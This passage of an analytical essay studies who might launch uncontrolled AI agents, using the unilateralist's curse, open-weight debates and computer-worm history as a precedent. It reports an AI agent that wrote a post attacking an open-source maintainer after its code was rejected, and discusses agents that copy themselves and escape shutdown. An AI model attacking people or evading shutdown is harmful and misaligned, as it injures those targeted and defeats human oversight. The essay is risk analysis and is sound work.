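Someone who launched an AI out of attachment to it might be more persistent than a misanthrope. They would want the agent to last, so they might pay its bills and repair it when it broke. They would trust it and so discount warnings that it could do harm. If it did cause trouble, switching it off could feel to them like killing a friend. Such a person would be horrified by most of what Aum wanted, but they do want an uncontrolled agent.

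### The reckless

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun had responded to a task labelled as suitable for beginners by proposing a change that might make the library slightly faster. The proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun and ran on an agent program called OpenClaw, then replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.

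The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the agent's operator had come forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh published and analysed the operator's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator said he wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. He gave it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine to protect his personal data, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. He told it to find bugs, propose fixes, set its own reminders and blog about its work. When it told him about a comment on a proposal, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

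The operator said he did not order the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, he told it to act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the attack and never explained why.

The agent's personality came from a plain-English text file. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. It contained nothing about harming people and none of the elaborate tricks used to get around a model's safety training. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator said he didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Someone who launches an agent carelessly may therefore not know what its instructions will be a week later.

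Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's direction or approval, 20% likely that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% likely that a human was pretending to be an agent. His evidence for the first explanation is 59 hours of continuous activity, and research and writing done too quickly for a person working by hand. But the operator is anonymous, no one outside has seen the agent's full logs, and the operator had an obvious interest in playing down his own part. The estimate seems fair, but it is one person's judgement, and he could only partly check the story.

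If the operator's account is roughly true, this was not a deliberate launch, because he could have switched the agent off at any time. The agent had gone quiet on GitHub by the time Shambaugh, who says he had asked for it to be shut down, wrote about the operator's statement. The operator's motives were ordinary. He was curious and found supervision tedious, and he kept going after the agent had hurt someone. Shambaugh suspects that he was too interested in the experiment to stop it. Someone with the same attitude could launch a self-funding agent with no off switch.

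Other reckless launchers would want attention, as the maker of ChaosGPT apparently did, or money. Within an hour or two of Shambaugh's story going viral, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. Shambaugh thinks this was probably an opportunist with no connection to it. Some projects sell agents as unstoppable, which suggests that some customers want an agent with no off switch. Hobbyists find the experiment interesting because the agent is independent, and attention-seekers get publicity from the danger. A profit-seeker usually gains nothing from losing control, but might accept it to save the cost of supervision or to keep the income out of reach of a court.

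Torres argued in 2016 that far more people could cause a disaster by accident than would cause one on purpose. In one example, 500 people out of ten billion have access to a doomsday button, and each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Torres made up the 1%, and the calculation treats the mistakes as independent, but it shows that a dangerous technology can cause a disaster even if none of its users intend one. Reckless launchers fall between Torres's two categories because they knowingly accept a risk but do not want the disaster.

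### Whether ability and motive will meet

Torres's button gives everyone the ability to destroy the world. In reality, the people who would like to cause mass death have rarely been able to. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that this could change. He thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require large facilities or rare materials, and so would put terrible power in the hands of extreme individuals. Bengio later drew much the same contrast.

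In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei suggests that ability and destructive motive may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. The angry loner who wants to kill many people lacks the skill. Amodei fears that a powerful AI would give the loner a virologist's ability but not the same restraint.

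Amodei gives three exceptions to his general claim. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Aum obtained sarin. None of them used a contagious pathogen, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people can already create new pathogens. This also supports Amodei's general claim, because if even a small fraction of those people had wanted to start a pandemic, we would probably have seen signs of it by now.

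The correlation may be weaker than the virologist example suggests. Amodei himself writes, in a passage quoted by Axios, that there is evidence that many terrorists are at least relatively well educated. Torres reports that well-educated, technologically literate men are the largest group in the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental organisation. So it is probably safer to say that people with the very highest levels of skill rarely have destructive motives.

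Amodei's argument also needs adjusting to apply to rogue AI. In this part of the essay, he assumes that AI systems do what people tell them, and he worries mainly about biological weapons. Far more people can install an agent program than can engineer a virus, and they don't need to have spent ten years in a profession where colleagues would notice if they became unstable. Programmers have released computer worms for many reasons, including curiosity. The main obstacle to launching a dangerous agent so far has been that the available agents weren't good enough, and a more capable open-weight model would remove that obstacle for everyone at once.

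Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use AI to kill on a large scale may not do it. A pathogen might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent individuals. Making one could take months even with an AI's help, and most disturbed people aren't that patient. He replies that this is "very flimsy protection", because motives change and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been willing to prepare for a long time. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes possible, but that the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

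Some of these obstacles would also deter people from launching an AI, because it is just as hard to aim and offers even less to someone with military fantasies. But launching one takes little patience, because once the person has done some initial work, the agent does the planning and waiting for as long as it can keep itself running.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think that causing existential harm is currently much harder for an individual than for several people working together, and that very few ideologies could persuade a whole group to take part. They also take comfort from this, but AI could weaken the obstacle because an agent could do the other members' work without sharing the ideology. Someone would still have to get past the agent's refusals, but people have more success at that than at recruiting others to cause existential harm.

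### The largest group and the most dangerous

Reckless people are almost certainly the largest group. They have ordinary motives and cheap tools, and some already let agents act unsupervised. People who would free an AI out of sympathy could become numerous as companion chatbots spread, but so far there is little sign that they are acting. Successionists are fewer, and committed misanthropes are the rarest. The successionists who have spoken publicly have not proposed releasing an AI.

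Bengio separates two of these possibilities in the poll in his FAQ. Assuming that a mid-sized company could afford a superhuman AI, he asks for the probability that someone intentionally gives it a catastrophic goal (P_B), and the probability that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself (P_C). If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C). With made-up values of 10% for P_B and 60% for P_C, the result is 64%, and it would still be 60% if no one intended a catastrophe. But P_C overstates the probability of a deliberate launch, because it includes people who don't understand what they are doing.

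Misanthropes with technical skill are probably the most dangerous group per person. They would choose a harmful goal, help the agent pursue it, and have no reason to stop when people began to get hurt. A reckless operator, by contrast, might be embarrassed into shutting the agent down. A successionist with access to a leading AI company's best model could do more damage than either, but there is no evidence that anyone with such access intends to use the model this way.

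## Why one willing person among many can be enough

None of these groups has to be large, because a launcher needs nobody's permission. If a thousand people could each release a dangerous agent and 999 of them decide against it, the last one can still go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When many people can each take an action alone, the action will happen more often than it should, even if everyone means well.

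One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. He thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and once they were breeding, nobody could undo his decision. Launching an AI agent that copied itself from machine to machine could be just as hard to undo.

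### How the model works

Bostrom and colleagues imagine N people who can each take the same action. Nobody knows V, the action's true value for the common good. Each person estimates V with a random error that is independent of everyone else's and zero on average. Everyone wants what is best for all, so each person acts if their own estimate is above zero.

If V is negative, nobody should act. A person gets this wrong when their error is big enough to push the estimate above zero. The probability of that is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. The chance that all N people hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them acts is:

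P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then acts about 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so someone acts 58% of the time. With twenty people it is 97%. The same calculation for more harmful actions gives:

| People able to act | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
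| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 74% |

Nobody in the model is biased. If the twenty people averaged their estimates, they would almost always get a negative number and not act. But the most optimistic estimate determines what happens, and it tends to be higher in a larger group. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

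The table also shows that the curse is weak when an action's harm is much larger than the usual error in estimating it. Small groups seldom do something obviously terrible. But people are far from agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and the same release might look catastrophic to Bengio and manageable to someone who expects AI to be a normal technology.

### Releasing weights and launching agents

Launching an agent from an open-weight model depends on two decisions, and the unilateralist's curse can affect both. A developer decides to publish the weights, and then someone who has downloaded them decides to launch an agent. Anyone with suitable hardware can make that second decision once the weights are public, so one optimistic developer can raise the number of potential launchers from a few to very many. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, developers decide whether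 to publish on their own judgement, without shared standards. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their guardrails deliberately removed.

Nobody can recall published weights, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) confirms, but a launch may be less permanent if the agent's host can still shut it down. Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse is milder for actions that people can undo, but it doesn't disappear. Undoing a mistake takes resources, and the harm may come before anyone notices the mistake.

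### Which launchers the model describes

The model best fits well-meaning people who launch an agent because they underestimate the danger. Some of the people Dean Ball met, who were convinced that computation could never be unsafe, seem to fit this description. Such people don't have to be typical, because in a large enough group somebody will believe that a release is harmless, however weak the case for that belief.

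Reckless launchers may misjudge the danger too, but they also want something for themselves, which the model leaves out. Suppose each person in the V = −1 example expects money or attention that they value at 0.5. They will then act if their estimate is above −0.5, which raises the chance that a given person acts from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five does from 58% to 84%. Better information would still help here, because anyone who learned that the true value was −1 would hold back. But it would not stop someone who cared more about the attention than about the harm to everyone else.

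The model assumes that V is the same for everyone, but successionists can differ from other people in what they value. A successionist and a critic could agree on everything an agent would do, including displacing humanity, and still disagree about launching it. Pooling their estimates would correct errors of fact but might only make the successionist more confident. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that when people have different values, the model no longer implies that someone acts more often than they should. The curse could still arise among successionists if they disagreed about whether a particular AI was a worthy successor, because the one with the lowest standards would decide.

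### When the launcher wants to do harm

A hostile launcher has not made this kind of error, so there is no estimate to correct. The risk depends on how many people can launch a dangerous agent and how likely each of them is to want to. If N people each have an independent probability p of launching one in a given year, the chance of at least one launch is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, but p now measures willingness. Torres's calculation about accidents with a doomsday button has the same form.

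Suppose each person able to launch such an agent has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. If ten million people are able, the chance that at least one does so that year is 63%. If ten thousand are able, it is 0.1%. Bengio's claim that one or a few genocidal people would be enough might therefore hold, but only if the means have spread widely enough to reach them.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last once many of its members could end it. He also considered ten thousand people, each with a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. The risk reaches 1% after about ten years and 50% after roughly 700. An earlier model of bioterrorism used the same probability, which was an assumption rather than a measurement. If the true probability were one in a million,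 the risk would reach these levels ten times sooner.

N is hard to estimate too. Sotos counts only people who could both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale, so he puts N for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are comparatively well known. For biotechnology, his search of a database of scientific papers found almost 180,000 people who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, though he thinks far fewer were engineering organisms. The number of people who have downloaded an AI model would also be a loose upper limit on N, because launching a rogue AI takes more than having the model.

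The formula gives the chance of a launch, but a launch can fail. Sotos assumes the weapon always works. If only one launch in a hundred led to catastrophe, the yearly risk with ten million people able to launch would fall from 63% to about 1%.

A later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), treats a hostile superintelligence as one more actor able to end civilisation. If 3,000 biologists each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year, civilisation's median survival time would be 231 years. Adding an AI with the same odds would shorten this by 28 days. Sotos accepts that an AI could be far more dangerous than a biologist, and calculates that one with a 5% yearly chance would add as much risk as 50,000 more such biologists. Even 5% may be too low for an agent told by its launcher to destroy humanity, because it could keep trying and would be limited by its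 ability rather than its willingness.

### Shared errors, unequal access and second chances

People who work on AI read many of the same papers and talk to one another, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all twenty people in the example made the same error, they would act as one person, and the chance of action would fall from 97% to 16%. If half the variance in their errors were shared, the chance would be about 65%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make it less useful to consult other people. Another commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru, so the majority view reflects only one person's judgement.

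Hostile launchers may not be independent either. One launch could inspire others. In that case, years with no launches would be more common than the formula implies, but years with launches would have several.

Access is also unequal. The calculation can easily account for this in the hostile case, because when the individual probabilities are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum. But a headcount is misleading, since a million people who can barely run an agent may matter less than ten engineers with access to a leading company's unreleased model. N can also change suddenly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how quickly different groups find a substitute for an AI model that its developer withholds, and assumes that each group does so independently. But if a developer's weights leaked, everyone could get them at once.

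Whether anyone could undo a launch is more contested. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, argues that the threat of an open-weight model taking over is limited because the best closed models are about six months ahead. If those closed models were aligned, their developers could use them to give warning and prepare defences. The essay also expects governments to clamp down on open weights after a first small disaster. This is good reason to think an early launch with a mediocre agent would be survivable. The argument is weaker for a very capable agent, which might avoid causing a small disaster before attempting a takeover. The essay also says that waiting for superintelligence to reveal its intentions would be folly.

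### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this.

People can pool their information and reasoning before anyone decides whether to launch. This may resolve their disagreement, but potential launchers often can't identify one another, and some of the information may be dangerous to share.

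A person who can't consult anyone can still correct for the curse by assuming that their own estimate is the most optimistic in the group and asking what the action is probably worth in that case. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally likely, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. If V is −1, using this threshold cuts the chance that at least one of the four acts from 50% to 9%. The right threshold rises with the number of people, so someone with a model that millions of others have downloaded should need a great deal of convincing.

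People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, each person can imagine one and act only if they think most of the group would approve. With five people and V = −1, a real vote would approve the action only 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that someone acts when each person decides alone. Even always letting the tallest member decide for the group would reduce that chance to 16%, the same as for a single person.

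Scientists have cooperated in this way before. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

However, nearly everyone has to comply. If fifteen of the twenty people in the original example promised never to act alone, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one of the other five would. A vote also has to include the right people. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who think an action is harmful may never acquire the ability to take it, so a vote among those who have the ability would be skewed in favour of acting. A vote among AI developers, for instance, would leave out everyone who had refused to build AI because they thought it too dangerous.

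In one well-known case, a person in AI held back. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of malicious use. *the hacker learns to trust*, another LessWrong post, recounts how a student, Connor Leahy, trained his own copy and announced he would release it on 1 July. He published his reasons, asked people to change his mind and read every reply. A conversation with OpenAI staff didn't persuade him. He decided not to release the model after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He still stood by most of his original arguments, but he had come to think researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous.

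This is almost exactly the deference that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and the post presents it as a way to avoid the curse. But Leahy's copy was weaker than the small version OpenAI had already released, so he gave up very little. A commenter also suspects that he changed his mind partly because important people had taken him seriously. The case shows that persuasion can work on someone who invites it, which a hostile launcher is unlikely to do.

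### The case for acting alone

Critics object that conformity also blocks good actions. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access presumably thought leaking was wrong, so Ellsberg would not have leaked the papers if he had followed an imaginary vote. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others, and argues that people already face enough pressure to conform. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) similarly suggests that people may already follow the principle by instinct, in which case following it deliberately as well would be excessive.

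Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than their failures. They also accept that the curse could have been useful in the past, if it offset excessive deference to authority. They claim only that in some settings the pressure to conform will be too weak to offset the curse.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, areas with little regulation and new technologies, and he says future AI belongs to all three. Society can tolerate a lot of individual overconfidence when institutions correct it afterwards. For example, a researcher who finds a promising but possibly unsafe drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Armstrong's view seems right for deliberate AI launches, since there may be no later stage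 at which anybody can reject the agent.

Extra caution also blocks fewer good actions than the critics fear, at least in the model. If the true value is +1 and four people follow the stricter threshold, there is still a 94% chance that at least one of them acts. The LessWrong post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says the harms are widely understood and altruists are only a minor factor. Neither condition clearly holds for AI, where the harms are disputed and many people who release models believe they are helping.

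The objection is harder to answer when the disagreement is about values. Someone who thinks AI systems are being held captive might compare freeing one to Harriet Tubman leading people out of slavery, and would not accept that a majority of humans should decide. Persuading that person would require an argument about what AI systems are owed and what a freed one would do.

### The dispute over open weights

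Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build and release a model like GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. EleutherAI's *why release a large language model* argues that holding back would be futile, because OpenAI's paper had shown how simple such a model was to build and several well-funded organisations were already copying it. The group expected the top 1% of dangerous actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and saw no way to keep the technology from them. It also thought safety researchers needed access to large models. But it said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", because nobody could know what the model might do.

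EleutherAI's claim of futility answers the curse by saying that one developer's restraint achieves nothing if someone else is bound to act anyway. Whether that holds depends on who is waiting for the model. In Commey's analysis, a group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year gains only a fraction e^(−λt) of the model's usefulness from its release, measured t years later. He sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, so they gain 39% after one year, because 61% of them would have found a substitute by then. Someone with no other route to the capability gains all of it. The rates are illustrative, and Commey does not conclude that developers should withhold their models, since release may help defenders too. Still, a lone misanthrope or a careless hobbyist is much closer to the person with no other route, so EleutherAI's argument is weakest for the people most likely to launch a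 rogue AI deliberately.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against promising in advance to release weights regardless of the risks, and calls for independent evaluation of potentially dangerous models before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on how safe a developer has shown its model to be. Either policy would replace the judgement of one optimistic developer with a shared standard. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) takes the opposing view, warning that withholding the best models because of speculative risks could create a "digital feudalism".

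A single dissenter can also undermine a shared standard. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse applies equally when any one member of a group can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. If all but one of the capable developers agreed to withhold a dangerous model's weights, the last could defeat the agreement by publishing the weights of an equivalent model.

One actor can also do a lot of good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a "flipside" of the curse, in which a single state finds and shares a way to align AI that other states are then likely to adopt. That could prevent many accidents, but someone launching an AI with hostile intent would have no reason to use the method.

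## Computer worms as a precedent

Computer worms have already provided a partial test of the argument that one willing person is enough. A worm is a program that copies itself across a network by exploiting security flaws in widely used software. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes worms from viruses, which attach themselves to files and need some action by a user to spread. Many people have had the skill to write a worm, and none of them needed permission to release it. Once copies were running on thousands of strangers' computers, the worm's author usually could not recall them. This makes worms the closest historical precedent for launching an AI agent that nobody can stop.

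### An experiment with an off switch

The first programs called worms had a useful purpose. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe their work at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 networked computers mostly sat idle at night. A copy of the worm would check whether another machine was free and, if it was, load a new copy onto it. The copies stayed in contact, and if one stopped responding, the others replaced it. Shoch and Hupp left out any code for writing to a disk so that colleagues would trust the worms on their machines.

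One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, and whenever someone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. Some of the computers were in locked rooms. The researchers suspected that one copy had been corrupted on its way to a new machine, so that it could still spread but no longer run properly. They stopped the worm with an emergency measure they had built in, a special message that halted every copy, but 100 machines around the building were left dead.

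Shoch and Hupp later found other ways a worm could grow too large. For example, if a network fault separated the two halves of a two-part worm, each half lost contact with the other and started a replacement, so there were two worms when the connection came back. They improved the controls and wrote a separate program to monitor the worms' size. After that the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

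Shoch and Hupp kept a working means of stopping their program, so their experiment was not a deliberate launch in the sense used here. But they were careful and knew their network well, and they still failed to predict what a small worm would do overnight.

### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a worm with no such switch on 2 November 1988. He started it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide where it came from. According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*, the worm broke into machines by exploiting flaws in a mail program and a program for looking up users, guessing passwords, and using logins that one computer accepted from another without a password. It reached thousands of the 60,000 or so computers then on the internet.

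Morris had tried to keep the worm from overloading machines. Before installing itself on a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. An administrator could have kept it out by making the computer always report a copy, so Morris had the worm install itself anyway after every seventh such report. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* calls this ratio a fatal design flaw. Morris had underestimated how often the copies would check the same machine. A computer that reported a copy 70 times would have taken on about ten more, and many machines became so overloaded that they could do no other work. Morris contacted a friend, Andy Sudduth, who posted anonymous instructions for defeating the worm, but a broken gateway between networks blocked the message.

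Because of the one-in-seven rule, the Morris worm closely resembles a reckless launch. Morris apparently meant to run an experiment, not cause a disaster, though he was prosecuted for it. But he knowingly used the rule to make the worm harder for other people to stop, and the rule caused most of the damage and left him unable to stop the worm himself.

### How fast a worm spreads

In July 2001 somebody released Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, explains that each copy of the first version used the same starting value to generate "random" addresses, so every infected machine worked through the same list, mostly trying computers that were already infected or not vulnerable. An almost identical version that chose its starting value at random appeared a week later and infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours.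 One estimate put the cost of Code Red and its successors at over $2.6 billion.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this outbreak with an equation that also describes simple epidemics:

da/dt = K a(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, t is time, and K is the number of new machines that each infected machine infects per hour at the start. To derive the equation, suppose there are N vulnerable machines, of which aN are infected. Each infected machine picks addresses at random, and only a share 1 − a of the vulnerable machines it finds are still uninfected, so it infects K(1 − a) machines an hour. Multiplying this by aN gives the total number of new infections per hour, and dividing by N gives the equation.

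While a is tiny, 1 − a is almost 1 and the number of infections doubles at regular intervals. Growth in the total is fastest when half the machines are infected, and then it tails off. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the time at which the worm has reached half the vulnerable machines. Staniford and colleagues found that K = 1.8 per hour fitted the main outbreak of Code Red reasonably well. That value implies that each infected server infected about 1.8 others an hour at the start, but only 0.18 an hour by the time the worm held 90% of the vulnerable servers.

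The model assumes that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak, that the number of vulnerable machines stays fixed, and that every copy works equally fast. These are fair approximations for a few hours, but they become less accurate as people respond or the worm strains the network.

### Slammer and the limits of the model

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software and strained the internet almost at once. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured an early doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which made Slammer roughly a hundred times faster than Code Red.

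At that speed, one copy would become two after 8.5 seconds and four after 17 seconds. Slammer is known to have infected at least 75,000 machines. Reaching that number would take slightly more than 16 doublings, or about 140 seconds. The real worm took longer, infecting more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

The equation already accounts for part of the delay, since late copies mostly reach machines that are already infected or immune. The rest came from the network. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, but a copy of Slammer sent itself out as fast as its connection allowed, to an average of about 4,000 addresses a second. The copies soon filled the available connections. Vern Paxson, one of the researchers who studied the worm, explained in a message to network operators that one infected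 machine could often fill a link by itself, so further infections behind the same link did not increase the worm's overall rate.

The slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* suggest that Slammer spread like a textbook worm for only about the first 40 seconds. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report that it reached its full scanning rate of more than 55 million addresses a second after about three minutes, when parts of the network had run out of bandwidth. Some networks shut down under the load.

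Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Although the worm carried no instructions to damage anything, its traffic alone caused cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble with the emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington.

### Why people released them

Worms also give some evidence about motives, which is scarce for AI. Weaver and colleagues list eight:

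| Motive | What the author wants | Worms named as examples |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental curiosity | To try out the technology | Morris worm, ILoveYou |
| Pride and power | To show off knowledge and the ability to hurt others | None |
| Commercial advantage | To profit from disrupting a market or a competitor | None |
| Extortion and criminal gain | To make money from threats, theft or spam | Sobig |
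| Random protest | To disrupt networks and infrastructure | None |
| Political protest | To publicise a cause or silence its opponents | Yaha |
| Terrorism | To cause economic damage | None |
| Cyber warfare | To weaken another country | None |

The student who wrote ILoveYou had proposed it as a thesis project. Sobig turned infected machines into spam relays, and Yaha attacked Pakistani government websites on behalf of Indian causes. The representative list by Weaver and colleagues shows that by 2003 curiosity, crime and politics had each produced at least one real worm, while terrorism and war were still possibilities that the researchers wanted defenders to consider. The list does not count the worms under each motive, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of worm writers were merely curious.

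The worms' payloads, the parts that do something besides spreading, are better evidence that few worm writers wanted a catastrophe. By far the most common case was a missing or broken payload. This fits people who were experimenting or showing off, although a broken payload may have been meant to do harm. Some worms erased data, but Weaver and colleagues had not yet seen anyone use infected machines to attack the internet as a whole, even though a worm could have supplied 100,000 or more of them.

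Fourteen years passed without a very destructive worm, possibly because of restraint, but that was a poor reason to expect another fourteen. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A few weeks later, in June, NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026).

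The known motives may also be unrepresentative, because they come mostly from worm writers who were identified or who announced a cause. Moore and colleagues could not identify who wrote Code Red or Slammer. Slammer's code had no comments or signature, and nobody located the first infected machine. The researchers could tell only that its author was a decent but unremarkable programmer who had borrowed much of the code from a published example. If careful and malicious writers are harder to catch than curious students, the record will make worm writers look more innocent than they were.

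Weaver and colleagues give Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as an example under "random protest" of someone with the patience to write a truly destructive worm. A worm would have suited him better than an AI, since worms break computers. So some people who might release a worm would have no interest in launching an AI agent. None of the eight motives resembles an independence launch, because none involves wanting a worm to be free for its own sake. We can therefore learn little from the history of worms about successionists or people who would free an AI out of sympathy.

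### Repeated releases

Other people released worms despite Morris's experience. Moore, Shannon and claffy mention the WANK worm of 1989, whose name stood for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", and the Ramen and Lion worms of early 2001. Code Red II appeared within three weeks of Code Red's successful version and used the same flaw, but was written from scratch. Nimda followed in September and spread partly through the back doors that Code Red II had left on infected machines.

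Earlier worms gave later authors ideas, code and sometimes ready-made access to computers. Slapper's author, for instance, took the source code of an earlier worm, Scalper, and added a new way of breaking in. Weaver and colleagues also describe toolkits that supplied most of a worm, so the user had to add only a little code. An open-weight model with a free agent program could serve as a similar toolkit.

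This is good evidence that somebody will release a self-spreading program when many people can. It doesn't show how likely any one person is to do so, because nobody knows how many people could have written a worm but chose not to. The number of releases is also uncertain, since a worm with faulty spreading code usually fails to spread and may never be noticed.

Morris risked his career and criminals risked prison, but they also had no reason to think that a worm might kill them. Someone who believed an AI agent could wipe out humanity would need a much stronger motive to launch it. The record of worms is therefore more worrying as a guide to people who would launch an agent recklessly, expecting the result to be harmless or at least tolerable, than to people who want everyone dead.

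### Authors who misjudged their own programs

Several authors overestimated or underestimated how much their worms would spread. Morris's worm copied itself too often. The first version of Code Red hardly spread because its random number generator always started from the same value. Mistakes in Slammer's random number generator made individual copies skip large parts of the internet, and Weaver and colleagues think its extreme speed was an unintended result of fitting it into one packet.

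Mirai also had unintended effects. In 2016 a group of criminals used it to take over devices such as routers and internet-connected cameras and flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic from them. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, the attack also hit Dyn, a company that translated website names into network addresses. Many users in the United States and parts of Europe lost access to Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue. The criminals could still give Mirai orders, so it is a weaker parallel for loss of control than the Morris worm, but they evidently did not confine the damage to their target.

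A launcher's belief that an AI agent will stay small or harmless is therefore weak evidence that it will. The history of worms also suggests that many launches would fail, because it is difficult to write a self-sustaining program that works the first time. But a minor correction can turn a failed program into a successful one, as happened with Code Red within a week.

Some worm authors built in limits. Code Red was supposed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July 2001, and nearly every copy did. However, some infected machines had the wrong date on their clocks and kept spreading it, so the worm was still active when its monthly schedule allowed it to start again on 1 August. By the end of that day it had infected roughly 275,000 machines. *Strategies of Computer Worms* (2005) reports that many worms never stop because the routine that should end them has bugs, and that other people alter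 existing worms so that they run forever. If someone launched an AI agent with an expiry date, the date might likewise not work, and anyone who obtained a copy of the agent could remove it.

### Worms released to help

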